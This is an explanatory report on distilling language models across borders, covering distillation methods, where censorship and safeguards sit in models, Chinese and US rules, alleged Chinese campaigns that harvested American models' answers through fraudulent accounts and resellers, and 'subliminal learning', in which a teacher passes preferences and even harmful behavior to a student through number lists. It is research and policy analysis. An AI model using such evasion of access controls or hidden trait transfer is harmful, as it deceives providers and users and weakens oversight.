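# Cross-border distillation and the value constraints of national AI models

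## What distillation is and what value constraints a national model carries

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink large models into small ones that cost less to run. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also use it on a competitor's model, including one from another country. They send the model questions, collect the answers and train their own model on them.

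Besides giving a language model abilities, developers train it to decline some requests and to answer others in a particular way, which makes distillation a political matter as well as a commercial one. A value constraint is a trained tendency to refuse, avoid or slant answers for political, moral or safety reasons. A national model is one that a company or institute develops under one state's laws or backing and shapes to that state's political requirements. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, gives the Chinese government's position when a user asks about Taiwan. Anyone who distills or retrains such a model may end up with its abilities, its constraints, or both.

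### Probabilities, text and scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it uses to compute those scores.

The original form of distillation has the student match the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with image and speech classifiers, but the idea carries over to language. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a BMW still gives some small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between those wrong answers hold information about how the classifier generalizes, and a plain label throws it away. To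 bring it out, Hinton and colleagues divided each score $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before converting it into a probability:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 2 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities come to 98, 1.8 and 0.2 percent, and a student would barely notice the last two. At $T=4$ they come to 63, 23 and 14 percent. The student trains at the same temperature to reproduce them and also, usually with less weight, to give the correct label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the whole loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in one line:

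$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, P_{\text{student}}^{(1)}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and equals zero when they agree. CE, the cross-entropy, penalizes the student for giving the correct answer $y$ a low probability, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor $T^2$ compensates for higher temperatures, which weaken the training signal from the first term by about the same factor.

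On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network trained normally made 146 errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained, as a "student", to match the outputs of a larger "teacher" network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits, an early hint that training data can carry more than their visible content.

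For language models the same comparison runs over every token of a text. It needs the teacher's full probabilities at each position and, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, a teacher and student that cut text into the same tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models usually provide neither. What remains is black-box distillation, which uses only the text that the teacher returns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains what then happens to the loss. The single token that the teacher wrote takes the place of its whole distribution, and the formula collapses to

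$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the teacher's answer and $p_\theta$ the student's probability. This is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, except that a model wrote the examples. *SODA* (2026) calls it the practical reality for anyone distilling a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude.

In principle, distilling from text alone loses little, because enough samples reveal the teacher's distribution, but in practice the student tends to copy surface habits. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, drawn from a pool of 200,000. Plain imitation raised the student's score on everyday chat questions from 50.0 to 50.6, against 51.7 for the teacher, and lowered it on two of three other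 question sets. They then trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when its answers passed as the teacher's. That student reached 52.1 and shared fewer stock phrases with GPT-5 than the plain imitator did. The margins are narrow and another OpenAI model did the scoring, though human raters also preferred the second method. Ye and colleagues call it generative adversarial distillation, which is unrelated to "adversarial distillation", a US government memorandum's term for large-scale distillation that violates the model provider's terms.

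Imitation has a further weakness: the student studies only situations that the teacher gets into, and never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely pass through the positions a novice reaches. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token of it. The score is the reverse KL divergence,

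$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\big]$$

with $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ the teacher. "Reverse" refers to the order of the two: the average now runs over text from the student. As *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts it, the student determines where the supervision falls and the teacher supplies the target. A token that the student favored and the teacher finds improbable earns a penalty, and training makes it rarer. The student therefore settles on one of the teacher's ways of answering instead of spreading itself thinly across all of them.

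The method takes much less computation than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team, in which the method reached 74.4 percent on a mathematics competition test with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 percent with 17,920 hours. But the method requires the probability that the teacher model assigns to text it did not write. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can compute this, but a customer of a closed model usually cannot. A developer distilling a closed American model therefore mostly has to work from its text, while one who starts from an open Chinese model can use every method described here. Thinking Machines used Qwen models as both teacher and student.

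Retraining an open-weight model doesn't require a teacher. The developer downloads the weights and continues training them on data it chooses. The result is a derived model, as a distilled student is, but it keeps everything in the original weights that the new training doesn't change. A distilled student learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal on the material the developer chose.

| Route | What the developer needs | Who writes the training text | What the model trains on |
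|---|---|---|---|
| Original distillation | Teacher's full probabilities, same tokens | Anyone | Teacher's probabilities for every possible token |
| Black-box distillation | Teacher's answers | Teacher | The tokens in those answers |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher's probabilities for a given text, same tokens | Student | Teacher's score for each token |
| Retraining an open-weight model | The weights | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |

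Developers also combine these routes. Thinking Machines mentions models that started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 weights and were then trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1.

### Where the constraints sit

A developer can constrain a model at three points. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text. The model will know little about what that text omits. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), note that decades of online censorship have left Chinese-language text with little material on protests. The second is post-training, in which the developer trains the model on example answers and human ratings, and sets most of its manner and its refusals. Finally, a company that hosts the model can add filters, which are separate software that checks questions and answers and blocks some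 of them.

Only pretraining and post-training leave anything in the weights. Post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and the pretrained model already reflects the norms and gaps of its text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore warns against picturing post-training as a thin layer over a neutral core. Filters sit outside the weights, so an operator can switch them off without any training. DeepSeek-R1 has both trained constraints and filters. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A user who downloads the weights avoids those filters but still gets the trained refusals, as Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* using a locally run copy.

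An informal test from early 2024 suggests that some models had political censorship in versions people could run themselves before R1, which Naseh and colleagues believed to be the first. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put the same political questions to Chinese models on their official sites and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models where the companies' keyword filters do not apply. An earlier DeepSeek model gave pro-government answers in both places, while models from Alibaba and Baichuan sometimes changed their answers with the platform. Yu used only seven statements and a few open questions, and some models contradicted themselves between attempts, so the test is better evidence that censorship exists in both the filters and the models themselves than of which company censors most.

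A distilled student inherits none of these layers directly. It receives only text or probabilities from the teacher, so a constraint can pass to it only by showing in them. A developer who asks a Chinese model only for mathematics will get no refusals about Tiananmen, although experiments suggest that values can transfer through unrelated data. A student can also acquire in its weights a constraint that the teacher had only in the software around it. This happens when a filter replaces the teacher's answer with a refusal and the developer keeps that refusal as training text.

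### What the Chinese and US rules require

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Article 7 requires training data and underlying models to come from lawful sources. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Article 20 allows the internet regulator to have a service offered from abroad blocked if it breaks the rules.

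Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator only from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Article 2 exempts companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The duties therefore apply to public services, and a set of weights does not trigger them by itself. This is narrower than Pan and Xu's description of the Measures as requiring government approval of all Chinese language models before release. Even so, the regulator counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024.

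The working detail is in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers all three layers:

- **Training text:** providers must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy".
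- **Trained behavior:** at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, and the standard suggests fine-tuning on specially labeled safety data as one way to get there.
- **Hosted service:** providers must screen what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

The standard also limits refusals. Its reference tests include at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not, and the second set has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model therefore has to answer many questions about China while staying within the bounds of Article 4. It is uncertain how strictly officials apply the standard, and CSET, the Georgetown University center that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter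 parts are in such a competitive industry.

US federal policy calls for truth-seeking and ideologically neutral language models, but only in government procurement. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to procure only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological Neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) is the only dogma named in the neutrality principle.

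Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). The order allows exceptions for national security systems and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. An American company that ignores both principles risks its federal contracts but can still sell to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that ignores Article 4 can be ordered to suspend its service.

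### Political censorship and safeguards

Article 4 lists subversion and terrorism together, but the two produce different kinds of constraint. Safeguards are value constraints meant to prevent harm, such as refusing to help build a weapon, and most developers in most countries train similar ones. Political censorship means refusing to answer, or giving state-approved answers, on topics that models from other countries discuss freely. Naseh and colleagues call these two kinds "global" and "local" censorship, and they count a refusal as local only if other companies' models do not also refuse the question.

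An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China proved to be a poor measure of Chinese censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. The team built a new set, discarded every prompt that any of three reference models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that R1 alone censored. All three reference models were American, so the method cannot detect a slant that American models share.

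In 97.3 percent of those cases, R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China instead of openly refusing. Counts of refusals will miss most censorship of that kind.

With that caution, the best comparison of refusal rates across countries comes from Pan and Xu. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from outside China, aiming for 100 separate conversations with each. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The other models' refusal rates ranged from zero for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 2.8 percent for a version of Meta's Llama 2.

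DeepSeek also gave wrong answers more often, with about 22 percent of its responses missing the key facts entirely, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu tested two explanations for the gap other than regulation. If it came only from Chinese-language training text, asking in English should close most of it. Refusals fell in English, but by much less than the difference between the two groups of models. If Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should also refuse harmless questions, yet the groups were much closer together on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, whose tested version predates the Measures, refused least among the Chinese models. That fits an effect of regulation, but ChatGLM's academic origins could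 explain it equally well, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are dated, and the size of the gap is the more durable finding. Because the researchers reached the models through their providers' interfaces, they could not tell whether refusals came from the model's weights or from a filter.

### Stripping, adding and laundering

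Stripping a value constraint means removing it while keeping the model's abilities. Lin describes groups that fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, producing versions that still reasoned well and refused fewer political questions. Naseh and colleagues tried adding a constraint instead, by injecting censorship into student models during distillation.

Laundering means passing a model's abilities through further training so that their origin or constraints are no longer visible. It can happen without any intent to deceive. GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists, runs on Alibaba's Qwen, but a geologist could not tell this from its name. Pan and Xu cite it in discussing the concern that companies outside China may unknowingly pass on Chinese censorship.

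## How Chinese developers gather training data from American models

The most capable American models are closed, so a Chinese developer that wants to distill one has to collect its answers in bulk. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from training competing models on those answers, and Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to its Claude models in China. During 2026, American companies and government agencies accused at least eight Chinese firms of collecting the answers anyway. Anthropic alone attributes some 200 million exchanges (each one request and the model's answer) to them.

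### The steps of a campaign

A developer starts a campaign by choosing an ability that its own model lacks. The accused firms mostly wanted coding, reasoning and tool use, in which a model operates other software. The developer then prepares many varied requests that call for that ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. A single such request is unremarkable, but the developer can use the answers to tens of thousands of variations as a training set.

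Next the developer needs access to an American model. Gray-market resellers, which US agencies call "transfer stations", sell this access to Chinese customers. A developer can also obtain a model's answers to other people's questions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, while Moonshot AI and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

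A student model learns more from the steps that led to an answer than from the answer alone, so several firms tried to get Claude to write out its reasoning. Developers then grade what they have collected, discard the poor answers and put the rest into a consistent format, often using the American model for this work too. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, had Claude clean up reasoning that the company had collected from Claude earlier.

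Finally, the developer trains its own model on the remaining data, usually by fine-tuning it on the example answers. It can also use the American model in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can serve as the reward.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University followed most of these steps on a small scale. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes their November 2024 paper. The researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

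### The evidence and its sources

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House committee on competition with China. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes OpenAI's more specific claims that it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, and that it knew employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. OpenAI can observe accounts and requests on its own service, but not what DeepSeek does with the answers. It was also complaining to lawmakers about a competitor. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood stated that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

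Anthropic gave the first detailed counts on February 23. It attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (about 150,000). DeepSeek's exchanges included requests for politically safe answers to sensitive questions.

Anthropic linked accounts to companies using network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations from other American firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

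These details are hard to explain as ordinary use, but outsiders cannot check them because the logs are private. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because it competes with all three companies and supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argued in the same report that the campaigns "reinforce the rationale for export controls".

In April the White House took up the companies' case in a memo to federal agencies, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The American think tank SCSP collected these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and warned that they are allegations by the provider and "not independently verified counts".

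On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese firms. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

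The agencies could examine activity across four American developers, each of which sees only its own traffic. But their advisory is not fully independent of the companies' reports. According to SecureWorld's detailed summary, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory's findings include MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already reported in February.

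The agencies say that DeepSeek used data from its campaign to train its V3 and R1 models, and that the campaign targeted American models including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the American models the agencies list, only some variants of GPT-4 were out by then, so answers from the others can only have gone into later versions.

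The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. It also describes the advisory as part of a wider push by the administration, which has since considered sanctions.

Anthropic's second report, also from September, attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gives much larger numbers. The figures in the table cover different periods, and Alibaba's June and September counts overlap, so the figures are better for estimating the order of magnitude than for ranking the companies.

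| Company | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | Accused in the US advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May–July) | Yes |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Yes |
| Zhipu / Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Yes |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | No |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Yes |
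| SenseTime | – | No count | No |
| StepFun | – | – | Yes |

DeepSeek's figure rose eightyfold between the two reports. Its campaign may have grown that much, but Anthropic may also have become better at recognizing the traffic, and the later campaign included requests forwarded from DeepSeek's customers. The two September documents also differ on Moonshot. The agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public line. Anthropic mentions only the less capable Opus models in its account of Moonshot. It reports that Zhipu targeted Fable but gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

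Reuters' November 2026 review is the evidence that depends least on the accusers. Its reporters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described how they trained smaller Qwen models on foreign-language examples written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, after first improving the examples and rating their quality. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, summarized in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using similar methods.

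Reuters does not sell AI models, and it relied on what developers themselves wrote. But those documents include only what people chose to publish, so they confirm that the practice is common but not that the covert campaigns happened or how large they were. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instructions for companies to distill American models.

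### How much data this is

Anthropic's February totals come to about 670 exchanges per account:

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 670$$

A busy programmer could make that many requests over several weeks. But at its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from just over 3,500 accounts, which is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

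Anthropic does not report how long the answers were. If the average was 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, the February exchanges contained

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 32 \text{ billion tokens}$$

If each exchange averaged 500 tokens, the total would be 8 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long reasoning, it would be 160 billion. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the exchanges counted in September contained about 380 billion tokens.

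The February collection would add little to pretraining, which takes trillions of tokens, but it is very large for post-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on 800,000 R1 examples, which would come to 1.6 billion tokens at the same length as the February exchanges, or a twentieth of the February total. That total is about 1,500 times the size of the Shanghai set, which has 10,750 examples. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the smallest count in either report, are about 14 times the size of the Shanghai set.

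The number of exchanges can, however, be much larger than the number of training examples. When a model works on a coding task, each step may be a separate request. If each task took 40 steps, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover only 325,000 tasks. Most of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June went to cleaning data that Zhipu had already collected. Many of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges began as customers' questions, and Anthropic does not report how many the companies kept.

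Even if developers kept only one in ten of the exchanges in the February total, they would have 1.6 million examples, twice as many as in the R1 set, though most would belong to MiniMax. The companies therefore had access to ample material for post-training under fairly pessimistic assumptions, but it is harder to establish how much their models gained from it.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. The spokesperson said it was a "clear double standard" to call distillation an attack when Chinese companies do it, and that China would take countermeasures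 if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress them. The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distill Chinese models. Chen and Li add that the advisory gave no evidence. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

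The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Anthropic and the US agencies agree. Their complaint is about collecting answers without permission through false accounts, which the ministry's general defense of distillation does not address.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) supports the double-standard charge with examples. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, early American research models, were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Cursor, an American coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor co-founder admitted this after developers found Kimi's name in the software's responses.

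Alpaca and Vicuna support the claim that training on OpenAI's answers was once normal and drew little official anger. Composer 2 is a weaker parallel because Cursor retrained weights that Moonshot had published for others to use, so its fault was poor disclosure rather than unauthorized access.

Fudan also notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The court had treated training on lawfully acquired books as possible fair use but let the claims about pirated copies proceed. This distinction supports the American view that how a developer obtains its data matters even if training on it is allowed, but it also weakens the standing of at least one of the companies making the complaint.

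Fudan argues that American companies have spent billions of dollars on training and want government help to protect that investment from cheaper rivals. This is plausible, and Anthropic's own argument for export controls is consistent with it, but a commercial motive does not make the counts false.

### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, that these advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

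Fudan makes the most developed case for Chinese innovation. It points to features of DeepSeek's models such as multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. Distillation cannot account for these features, because a closed model's answers do not reveal how to build them. They are also much of the reason DeepSeek's models were cheap to run.

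Fudan's other technical argument is that progress now depends on reinforcement learning, which distillation cannot replace. This is less convincing, because Anthropic describes Chinese companies using Claude within reinforcement learning to write tasks and grade answers. Fudan also cites the popularity of Chinese open models, which is evidence of demand but not much evidence of where the models' abilities came from.

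The timing does not fit Washington's account well. In an Epoch AI chart reproduced by SCSP, which combines more than 50 tests into one index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and by only 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The sharp narrowing ended only weeks after the earliest date that the US agencies give for organized campaigns, and the gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. Earlier distillation that nobody counted may have contributed to the narrowing. A later comparison, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, is compatible with a larger role for the recent campaigns. As SCSP concludes, such scores cannot separate homegrown progress from gains due to distillation.

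A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could do this for their own models, and they have an obvious reason not to publish the results. Anthropic reports that distillation brought "significant uplift" in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no figures. Large amounts of text do not guarantee such gains. In the GPT-5 experiment described earlier, plain imitation barely improved the student's chat scores. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, claims only that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The evidence supports this better than Washington's stronger claim.

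As a rough comparison, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, reportedly forbade the company's researchers in 2023 to distill rival models, well before the US threatened sanctions over the practice. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, relays this from The Information, a technology news site, and adds that Zhang accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance's models.

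If the report is accurate, people in the industry thought that distillation gave a real advantage. But these companies differ in many other ways, and no outsider has confirmed that ByteDance's researchers obeyed. Anthropic and the US agencies also did not accuse Tencent, another large developer. In early September, its Hunyuan model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models.

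## How a teacher's values reach a student through unrelated data

The coding and reasoning answers that Chinese companies are accused of collecting rarely touch on politics or morals, but training on them could still pass on the teacher's values along with the skill. In experiments since 2025, students have taken on their teachers' preferences from lists of numbers, school mathematics and correct answers to science questions. Students have picked up anywhere from almost none to most of a teacher's preference, and researchers can only partly explain the difference.

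### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a model (the teacher) to love owls, had it continue lists of arbitrary numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model (the student) on the results. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup. Its prompt lists five numbers, beginning 192, 437, 362, and asks for up to ten more. The teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and the student never sees the instruction about owls.

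*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, the student named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than an untrained copy did. Computer code and written-out mathematics also carried such preferences. Cloud and colleagues also trained a teacher to behave harmfully in general, and its numbers carried that behavior even after the researchers removed those with negative associations.

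The strength of the transferred preference depends on how the developer trains the student. Many developers save money by training a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter, instead of the whole model. With about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, Feng and colleagues found that a fully retrained student named the cat as its favorite 3 percent of the time, while a student with the smallest possible adapter did so 87 percent of the time. They also produced the effect with larger adapters, by penalizing large changes to the weights or by adding more examples, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that adapters cause the effect. Full retraining needed far more data than a small adapter to transfer the preference, but this offers little reassurance because companies collect millions of answers.

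*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect often disappears when researchers test the student in a different context from the one they trained it in.

### Why shared starting weights seemed essential

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about one small training step. Here is a simplified version that measures the mismatch between two models by squared error. The teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small step $\varepsilon\Delta_T$ in the direction that most reduces some loss $L$, such as a penalty for not preferring owls. The student then takes a step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's on some input $x$, which can be anything.

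Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on $x$ for a small change in its weights. The teacher's step changed its outputs by about $\varepsilon J\Delta_T$, so the student's step points along

$$\Delta_S = \varepsilon J^{\top} J \Delta_T$$

and its overlap with the teacher's step is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. A small enough step reduces the owl penalty whenever training changed the teacher's outputs on $x$ at all, even if $x$ is a list of numbers.

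The theorem doesn't guarantee that the overlap lasts over many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether it does, using a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits with its ten outputs. The student started from the same weights, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It still recognized 55 percent of real digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The overlap was positive on 78 percent of the steps, though tiny on average. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

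The argument fails if the student starts from different weights from the teacher's. The student then has a different matrix, and training pushes it to close the whole gap between two unrelated models, though most of that gap has nothing to do with owls. The overlap is no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative. If the models differ in size, their steps cannot be compared.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a related explanation in the models' activations, the intermediate results a model computes between input and output. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the numbers the teacher writes shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost all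 of the effect disappeared. But each model has its own directions. Steering OLMo, another model, toward an animal or emotion made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the teacher and student need the same internal structures to link a preference to a pattern of numbers, and therefore the same starting weights.

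Transfer seemed to require that the teacher and student start from the same weights, which would rule it out between different countries' models. Developers who pretrain their own models begin from their own random weights, so Claude and Qwen start from different weights. On this reasoning, neither an American model's values nor a Chinese model's censorship could reach the other country's models through code or mathematics. Only models with a common base were at risk, such as two retrained copies of the same Qwen release.

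### Weak transfer between unrelated models

Under the theorem's assumptions, a shared start is sufficient for transfer, but the theorem does not establish whether it is necessary. The argument that it is necessary rested largely on experiments in which transfer between different models had failed.

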